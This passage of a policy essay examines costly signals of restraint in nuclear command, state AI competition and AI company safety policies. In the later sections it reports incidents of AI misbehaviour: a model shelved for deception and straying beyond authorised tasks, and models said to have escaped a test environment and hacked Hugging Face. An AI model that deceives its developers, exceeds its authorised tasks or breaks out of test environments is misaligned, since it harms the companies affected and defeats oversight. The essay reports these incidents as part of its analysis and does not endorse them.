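For example, the race could start between two hypothetical states that each store the warheads for 400 missiles in ten depots and can refit 20 missiles a day. If one state secretly began a day early, it could fire two missiles at each of its rival's depots and destroy them all. Each state would therefore want to start refitting at the first sign of trouble, and might mistake the other's routine convoys for one.

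Keeping some forces out of reach removes most of the temptation to strike first. If each state has four submarines at sea with 80 warheads apiece, an attacker that destroys the depots still faces 320 warheads. Spreading the stored warheads over 40 depots would increase the head start an attacker needs from one day to four, giving inspectors or satellites more time to detect it, but would also create more sites to guard.

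Re-arming could still alarm the other side even if a state has submarines. In a crisis, a state that has lowered its alert must choose between staying exposed and raising it again, which looks like preparation for war. A state that never lowered its alert doesn't face this choice. An agreed rule for returning to alert, including notice to the other side, would make the step easier to interpret but could not make it reassuring.

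Whether lower alert is safer overall depends on how dangerous the race to re-arm in a crisis is. Nobody has measured the figures involved, but suppose that constant high alert carries a 0.1% chance of a mistaken launch each year, and that lower alert reduces it to 0.01%. Suppose also that a serious crisis comes once in 20 years, and that the race to re-arm then adds a 1% chance of war. The average yearly risk under lower alert is 0.01% plus 0.05%, or 0.06%, which is less than the 0.1% under high alert. If the race adds more than 1.8%, lower alert is worse.

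The objection is most serious for states with small arsenals and no submarines that could survive an attack. Horowitz argues that these states are also the most tempted to automate. Notifications and hotlines suit them better than storing warheads separately, because neither makes their missiles easier to destroy.

### What a clear statement would specify

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". A government could start by saying exactly what the principle means for its own forces. The right-hand column below gives an invented example for a state that plans to ride out an attack.

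| Element | What existing promises leave open | A clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen before anyone may order a launch | Only nuclear explosions on our territory, confirmed by two separate sensor networks. Lost communications or a cyberattack are never enough |
| Human step | Who acts, and on what information | Two officers who can see the raw sensor data must each judge the attack real. No equipment can act for them |
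| Override | Who can stop the sequence | Either officer can. If one does not respond, that counts as a refusal |
| Scope | Which weapons, and when | All nuclear weapons, in peace, crisis and war, including after our leaders' deaths and after the first launch |

Governments will be least willing to publish the trigger, because they fear an attack that stops just short of it. They could instead publish a list of events that will never lead to a launch by themselves. North Korea's law rules out very little, because an attack that puts its command system "in danger" could mean almost anything. The override in the example works in the opposite way to the timer that Soviet engineers abandoned, under which silence would have counted as permission to launch.

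A rival still could not confirm most of this. But a precise statement can be proved false, so the government that makes it risks being caught in a lie. If a missile flew in a test after a command post had stood empty, or if a leaked manual showed equipment turning the key, the statement in the table would be false. The same evidence might be compatible with a promise to "maintain human control", because the government could say that a person had switched the system on.

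## How a government leading in AI could promise restraint

The government that leads in AI may have to promise not to exploit an advantage it does not yet have, which is harder than promising human control of weapons that already exist. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if rivals believed that AI was about to give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. A rival that expected the United States to use this advantage to destroy it as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call trampling, might start a war while it still could. By restraint they mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. They recommend that the United States consider restraint in its own interest, because a war would harm it.

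Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but the government could buy what they produce or take more control of them. Rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

A decisive advantage may be impossible. James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI probably couldn't make an attacker confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal. Nobody could test such a complicated attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its launchers at random. But a rival could still go to war over an advantage it wrongly expects. In another chapter,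 Karl Mueller of RAND points out that China might not want to stop American progress if it expects to copy the results and put them to better use.

### When a rival would rather fight

Suppose the rival would lose *c* in a preventive war and a larger amount, *V*, if it were trampled. If it puts the chance of being trampled at *p*, it expects to lose *pV* by waiting. It therefore holds off only if *p* is no higher than *c*/*V*, a condition Patell and Guest derive in an appendix. With invented losses of 100 from the war and 1,000 from being trampled, the rival attacks once *p* exceeds 10%.

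The rival reaches that figure only if it thinks three things are likely enough: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, and that the United States would use it to trample others. If the rival puts these chances at 80%, 80% and 30%, the product is 19% and it attacks. The United States could prevent the war by lowering the last estimate to 15%, which is much easier than proving that its intentions are harmless. If the rival put the first two chances at 50% each, the product would be 7.5% and it would hold off even without that change.

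Patell and Guest think such doubts are more realistic than certainty, and their case for restraint depends on those doubts. The promise may not need to last forever, because the rival might expect to catch up.

### Power shift and type shift

Two problems make it hard to infer a government's future behaviour from what it does now. One, which Patell and Guest call *power shift*, is that the incentives restraining a government today may have little effect on it once it is far more powerful. Trade sanctions, for example, would not deter a country that no longer needed to trade.

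The other problem is *type shift*, a change in what the government wants. An election could bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders could become more ambitious as they got closer to dominance. Their records would be a poor guide to how they would act then, since no government has ever had that much power.

Suppose the rival is certain that the current American government is restrained, but sees a 3% chance each year that it will permanently turn aggressive. If the advantage is three years away, the chance of a change by then is about 9%, and the rival in the example waits. If it is four years away, the chance is over 11%, and the rival attacks even though it knows the current government is restrained.

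Patell and Guest use this formula to argue that type shift can undermine a promise backed by a penalty for breaking it. But in their model, such a promise works only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from trampling. A government that turned aggressive later would face the same penalty and still hold back. Type shift therefore most weakens signals that only reveal current intentions. A penalty could still fail if the new leaders valued dominance more than anyone had expected or found a way to cancel the penalty.

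### Why an aggressive government would pay to look restrained

Patell and Guest assess the four kinds of costly signal that Quek identified. They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint.

In one of their models, a rival will attack unless the United States makes an expensive gesture, and the war would cost the United States 100. A restrained government would gain nothing from dominating anyone, so it would pay up to 100 for the gesture. An aggressive government would gain 500 from dominating the rival later, so it would pay up to 600 to prevent the war and keep that opportunity. An aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it.

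Kydd's condition for reassurance, that trustworthy states will take the greater risks, fails here because the untrustworthy state gains more from being trusted.

| Kind of cost | Possible form | Patell and Guest's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Money spent now on a gesture | Poor, because an aggressive government would gladly pay |
| Installment | Later upkeep that the government owes whatever it does | Poor, for the same reason |
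| Tying hands | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break | Some value, but probably not enough alone |
| Reducible | Assets that the government recovers if it keeps its word | Among the more promising, but untried and hard to make large enough |

In the example, tying hands would work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 500. Embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty, because voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, particularly if their country gains. Foreign governments could refuse to cooperate in future, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer to lead by out-innovating others rather than rule as tyrants.

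A promise is also more believable from a government with a record of restraint. In January 2026, *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the first year of President Trump's second term as marked by "overseas raids and threats of land grabs". A rival could reasonably give more weight to such actions, and to the killing of Iran's supreme leader a month later, than to a statement about AI.

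### Rules a government could adopt now

A model specification sets out how a developer wants an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems, and requiring a public process to remove it. A rival could read the specification but couldn't easily confirm that the systems followed it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

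Congress could require the president to consult it before attacking another country, which would make a secret decision to exploit an advantage harder. The law's effect would depend on its wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week, or that the president expects to last that long. An attack by AI systems might involve no troops and be over in a day, so a law with a similar definition might not cover the kind of attack that rivals fear.

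Some reassuring steps could also frighten a rival. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret AI weapons programmes, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were close. Suppose a rival sees an 80% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage if one were possible. The announcement lowers the rival's estimate that the United States would then trample it from 30% to 20%, but raises its estimate that such an advantage is possible from 50% to 80%. Its estimate of the overall chance of being trampled rises slightly, from 12% to 12.8%. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such measures probably outweigh this risk, because the announcement would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

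### Removing the option

A *foreclosure guarantee* is a step that makes trampling difficult or impossible later, even if the government then wants to do it. It is like throwing away the steering wheel in the game of chicken, except that the driver gives up the ability to hit the other car instead of the ability to swerve.

The United States could try to build only AI systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing superweapons. Mechanisms in the chips that run AI might enforce such limits, but the technology could take several years to develop. Alternatively, the United States could build systems that have these abilities but always refuse to use them against other countries. Developers do not know how to make refusals that reliable, and users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent.

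To verify such a promise, a rival would have to check every advanced AI system it knew about and rule out hidden ones. That might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a system that couldn't design a weapon might make a scientific discovery that people could turn into one. Blocking every such discovery would also block a lot of useful research.

The hardest problem is that AI systems help build their successors. A limited system could help create an unlimited one, so the guarantee would have to make each generation refuse to build a successor without the same limits. But developers want to be able to change an AI system's goals in case those goals turn out to be harmful. A guarantee that nobody could remove would reassure the rival, but developers would lose this safeguard against accidents.

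Patell and Guest also discuss *active shields*, weapons that can fire only after their owner has come under attack. The owner would have a reason to make its shield falsely detect an attack, and the rival would have a reason to hide a real one. A geographical limit is simpler, because a missile that switches itself off over a certain country only has to track its own position. However, that missile also could not be used to retaliate against that country.

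### Automatic penalties for breaking a promise

A dead hand is supposed to deter a rival by making punishment certain. The same idea can support a promise if the punishment falls on the deployer. Patell and Guest propose two versions.

Under an *escrow* arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently keeping a large number of AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them.

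The size of the deposit is also difficult to set. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of a $30 trillion economy, but only about 0.3% if AI makes that economy ten times larger. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A powerful aggressor might also take its assets back by force. It would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target, because the host could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on the target.

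With *automatic degradation*, a system would lock or destroy some of the deployer's own assets if it detected that the deployer had launched a first strike. It could, for example, cut power to important military data centres. Like an automatic launch system, it would need sensors, a trigger condition and perhaps an override, and deciding whether to include the override would be just as hard. An aggressive government could use an override to escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could cripple an innocent government. A rival might also fake evidence of a first strike to disable American data centres before attacking.

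Suppose again that an aggressive government would gain 500 units from trampling. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of disabling the mechanism first, the penalty must be at least 1,000 to deter it. If a mechanism that destructive has a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, its owner loses an expected 10 units a year. The government could also build new AI systems that the mechanism does not cover.

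The "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant told the UN Security Council that another had seriously failed to comply, sanctions would return by default unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But the snapback relied on governments to make the complaint and enforce the sanctions, whereas automatic degradation would have to work against a state that might be stronger than everyone else.

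Patell and Guest describe escrow, active shields and automatic degradation as speculative. They think the United States today is very unlikely to accept the loss of sovereignty these measures would involve, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different solution that doesn't require rivals to trust the leader. They argue that states will sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, by methods ranging from secretly degrading the training of an AI system to physically attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to deter anyone from seeking a monopoly.

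Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides can recognise. For the border battery in the first section, that line could be ten kilometres past the frontier, but AI development has no obvious equivalent. *Refining MAIM*, by the American AI safety organisation MIRI, argues that the red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack.

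States could also mistake ordinary events for hostile ones. A large data centre for commercial customers might look like a bid for dominance, and a failed training run might look like sabotage. Fearon notes that when a military system malfunctions, its owner may not know whether an enemy or an internal fault caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and they discuss inspections and joint off-switches. A joint off-switch that stopped both countries' projects together would resemble the stock exchange's five-second pause, which gave no trader an advantage.

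In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats more stable. They also argue that a state can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) against it. Patell and Guest object that a rival might earn that trust by demonstrating restraint.

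*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) partly supports the expectation of sabotage. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding superweapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. A government might therefore find it easier to persuade a rival of a shared danger than of its own good intentions.

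### What automatic sabotage would signal

A state could try to make the threat of sabotage more believable by automating it. Mueller mentions automation as perhaps the ultimate way to make retaliation credible, and compares it to the doomsday machine imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. One reason to doubt the threat is that leaders might hesitate to risk war over ambiguous evidence. A program that attacked data centres whenever it detected a forbidden project would remove that reason.

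A rival would learn much less about the deployer's aims from the program than from a machine that retaliates only after a nuclear explosion. A frightened state might want the program in order to prevent a rival's monopoly, but a state that already had the best AI might want it in order to protect its own monopoly. The program would look aggressive in either case, because it would attack in response to something the rival did on its own territory without harming anyone.

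False alarms would make the deployer seem less in control. Suppose one in 200 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and the program attacks 90% of these but also 5% of the others. Only about 8% of its attacks would hit a real bid. A rival that had given up on dominance would still have to expect attacks on its ordinary projects, so it would have less reason to comply. It might also hide those projects, which would make the program's information worse.

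The deployer would have trouble proving that the program existed. If the program relied on malware already inside the rival's computers, revealing enough to convince the rival could also help the rival remove it. Unlike announcing a backup command post, announcing such a program would also mean admitting to having hacked the rival's data centres, which the rival might treat as the start of an attack.

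### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects the threat of sabotage because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against trying to destroy a whole industry, but delaying one project might require reaching only a few sites. Mazarr's concern about misjudgement applies in both cases. He and two colleagues at RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's progress for signs of imminent danger.

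He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that these promises would not be enough, so he would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Companies and governments would disperse and protect data centres, and prepare society to keep working after an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, and would neither race to build advanced AI first nor try to slow it down. A country that expects to survive a setback has less reason to act on an uncertain warning, as does a country that expects to ride out a nuclear attack.

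Mazarr's argument depends partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country gains control. If he is wrong, or if leaders believe he is, resilience may not reassure a rival that fears permanent defeat.

In their CSIS paper, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because the United States still has nuclear weapons. This gives Americans a reason to be less afraid, but it gives China no information about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. They also expect AI to let the United States replace some soldiers with drones. China might welcome fewer American troops abroad but worry about the drones that replaced them. In *Exploring the Implications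 of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) gives the sabotage proposal as an example of hype about military AI.

Protecting data centres could alarm a rival that relies on being able to sabotage them. Like the city defences that Jervis classed as offensive, a well-protected AI project could free a state from the fear of retaliation. Mueller notes that a state can't both fully protect its AI industry and leave it vulnerable to reassure others, although he thinks most protective measures would hardly threaten anyone. These measures would be least alarming if both countries adopted them at about the same pace, so that neither could attack the other's projects while its own were safe.

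## How AI companies can show restraint

A government's promise to hold back may mean little unless the companies that build advanced AI hold back too. For a company, restraint can mean delaying a model, keeping it off the market or letting outsiders inspect it. Rival companies watch these steps to judge whether they can slow down without losing customers. The home government wants to know whether the company will cooperate with it, and foreign governments fear that it will. The public mostly wants to know whether the company puts safety before profit.

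### One act, several audiences

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called on leading AI developers to slow down or pause together. It warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that three days earlier Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the call.

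The reactions Fudan collected were sceptical. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, suggested that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The Fudan analysis, which gives a Chinese view, linked the call to the share sale. The call also committed Anthropic to little, because the company proposed a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries joined in and could verify each other's compliance.

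Audiences also drew different conclusions from a much more expensive act, Anthropic's refusal to change its contract with the Defense Department. In early 2026 the department asked the company to drop two restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. After Anthropic refused, the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The refusal gave Americans worried about surveillance good evidence that the company would lose revenue to keep its principles, but it also gave the Pentagon evidence that a supplier might refuse its requests. Fudan treated the restrictions as part of Anthropic's brand, and a foreign government could also notice that the surveillance rule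 protected only Americans.

A company that shows restraint by withholding a model from the public can still look threatening abroad. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it publicly. Instead, Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. By June about 150 had access, including NATO. A Russian official could reasonably see this as giving a powerful hacking tool to one side.

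Foreign governments also have reason to doubt that a company can keep its promises to them. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic shut down both models worldwide to comply with a rule that barred all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using them.

### The delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the first systematic study of costly signals in AI. It applied the four kinds of cost that Quek identified to governments and companies. An earlier paper, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), examined how easily a company could send a safety signal without doing the work behind it.

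CSET's best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. It contrasted the delay with the "system card" on risks that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the study's authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

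The chatbot's delayed release is weaker evidence of caution than CSET suggests, because outsiders can't see whether an unreleased product is finished. A company with an unfinished chatbot would also launch late. Suppose half of AI companies are cautious. If 60% of the cautious ones would hold back a finished chatbot, and 30% of the others would launch late for ordinary reasons, a late launch raises the chance that a company is cautious from 50% to 67%. If outsiders could confirm that the chatbot had been ready for months, and only 5% of incautious companies would hold back a finished one, the chance would be 92%. A company that wants credit for a delay should therefore give dated test results to an outsider before the delay begins.

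The delay also ended once a competitor had launched, so it showed that Anthropic was willing to let another company launch first, but not that it would accept falling behind.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety policies that set out how they will respond if a model becomes dangerous or a rival behaves in a certain way. People still make the decisions, so the responses are not automated, but a rival can read the policies in advance and try to interpret them.

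If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to a clause OpenAI added in April 2025 and described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

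Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

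An appendix contains promises that depend on competitors. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, they cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until it can.
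- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means roughly that AI would fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In its amended share-sale filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The first promise still has little effect unless Anthropic also has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have such a model.

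Each company's text supports at least three readings.

| Promise | As reassurance | As a threat | As an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "may adjust" its safeguards after a rival's risky release | OpenAI will keep its standards while others keep theirs | A rival that cuts corners won't keep its advantage for long | OpenAI can lower its standards and blame a rival |
| Anthropic will delay while it has a clear lead | Anthropic won't exploit a lead | Anthropic will speed up if a rival gets close | Anthropic can always decide that a rival is close |

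OpenAI's clause makes a poor threat, because the word "may" leaves the company free to do nothing and the public would bear much of the harm if it lowered its safeguards. It is more plausible to read the clause as an excuse for lowering them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. But OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders see when it had used the clause.

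Anthropic's second promise resembles a program that cooperates if it can confirm that the other programs will too. The standard of proof is hard to meet. Suppose four competitors all have strong safety measures, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of finding strong evidence of this for each. It then has only a 24% chance of finding the evidence for all four. In the other 76% of cases, Anthropic has no obligation under this promise, even though all four competitors have strong safety measures.

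The two policies could also interact badly. One careless developer could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards and release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic could still choose to hold back, and since April 2026 its policy has said explicitly that it remains free to pause.

### What the February change revealed

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also argued that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for a company to achieve without government help.

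Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

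Karnofsky is right about the text, but his defence also shows why the promise was a weak signal. A promise ties a company's hands only if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic took some criticism, and about three months later investors valued it at $965 billion. Nobody knows how they would have valued it under the old policy, but a rival weighing the next promise could see that breaking this one had not ruined the company.

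Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is better evidence about its resolve than about its aims. It shows that Anthropic would not promise to fall behind its competitors for the sake of safety. Its aims are harder to infer, because a company that cared only about profit would have dropped the commitment, and so would one that sincerely believed it could do more good by staying at the front.

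### Delays and inspectors

Several acts in 2026 went beyond promises.

| Act | Cost to the company | What outsiders can observe | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Lost sales and prestige | No release, plus OpenAI's account of why | Easily, by releasing this model or a later one |
| Anthropic gives METR staff inside access (October) | Staff time and the risk of critical reports | METR's reports, apart from redactions | It could end the access, but people would notice |
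| OpenAI admits four groups of assessors (November) | Similar, but within agreed limits | Their reports, perhaps late and with redactions | It could let the agreements lapse |
| Six companies agree to hire outside auditors (due by 31 December) | Fees, staff time and perhaps embarrassing findings | Whether each company hires an auditor | The commitment is voluntary, but leaving could anger the White House |

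OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) relays the company's explanation that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision therefore made OpenAI look willing to hold back a model, but it also made the company's control over its models look weak. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so the delay lasted only some weeks.

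An earlier delay had also been short. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow development of the first Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and described the safeguards it would need for release. The model was on the market by 11 September. This is what a conditional safety policy is supposed to produce if the safeguards work, but an outsider can't tell whether the month was spent on necessary safety work or ordinary preparation.

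Inspectors can help AI companies show restraint. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

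The White House commitment covers more companies but is less specific. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may begin without a common standard. A foreign government may also doubt an audit that the American government arranged.

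### What redactions cost

A company that opens its records to inspectors has good reasons to keep some findings secret, because a report could expose a trade secret or help someone build a weapon. But the company would also like to hide embarrassing results, and readers can't tell from a redaction which reason the company had.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. If 80% of companies with a problem would redact the key evidence, and 40% of companies without one would do so for legitimate reasons, a redaction raises the reader's estimate to 33%. Suppose also that an inspector who has seen the full evidence is allowed to publish a judgement on whether the redactions hide anything important. If the inspector would clear 95% of companies without a problem and 10% of companies with one, clearing the company lowers the estimate to 5%. The company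 can therefore keep its secrets and recover most of its credibility, provided it can't edit the inspector's judgement.

Anthropic's policy partly follows this approach. The company discloses that each redaction exists, and outside reviewers of its risk reports comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. However, the policy automatically requires such a review only for a report on a highly capable model, and only if the company's leaders, its board or its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, judges that the report omits important information. The Trust can also request a review of any report, though that review may be private. As a further check, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

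METR's first findings from inside Anthropic show how outside inspection works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. A company would give that reason whether it was trying to avoid a race or protecting its lead. But METR also published its view that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and this public criticism makes any favourable findings it later publishes more believable.

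### Why commercial motives blur the signal

Holding a model back can be profitable. It advertises how powerful the model is, appeals to cautious customers and may encourage rules that burden smaller competitors. Suppose withholding a model for two months costs $300 million in sales but brings $400 million worth of publicity and trust. Even a company with no interest in safety would withhold it, so observers would learn nothing about a company's motives from the delay.

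A company can also give up little by pausing, for reasons that outsiders discover only later. In September 2026, Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by postponing a large training run, because it can use the computers to serve paying customers.

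The scope of a pause matters as well. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Commenters in an online discussion of the announcement, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, noticed the word "some" and speculated about investors. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power it normally used for such training and how much it had left idle.

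A profitable safety measure still makes people safer, and it may last longer than an unprofitable one as long as customers keep rewarding it. A rival trying to predict a company's behaviour should therefore ask what the company would do if safety stopped being profitable. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative than its call for a pause, because the company kept its restrictions after they had become very expensive.

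### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

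The signers included Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The two camps want opposite things from Anthropic, so they probably signed for different reasons. The statement is good evidence that many informed people distrust the company, but weaker evidence that its models are more dangerous than others. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, gave a more mixed assessment. It praised Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and commitment to outside audits, but found that companies' frameworks in general "have weak teeth".

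Anthropic's published position is that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its policy doesn't require a pause. The company and the critics therefore disagree partly about how rivals would respond. Pausing alone might achieve little if rivals would catch up within weeks and take fewer precautions, but it could slow them too if they are hurrying because of Anthropic's progress. METR's evidence that Anthropic is speeding up doesn't settle this, because it concerns only Anthropic's own pace.

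### Rewriting a vague pledge

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company would rather never build superintelligence than let humanity lose control of its future. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

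Companies can choose to write more precise rules. TechSpot describes an internal OpenAI rule that requires staff to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The trigger and the action are both clear, and unresolved doubt is a reason to stop.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead is useful to rewrite because it already has a trigger and an action. The right-hand column shows an invented version.

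| Element | Anthropic's promise | Explicit version |
|---|---|---|
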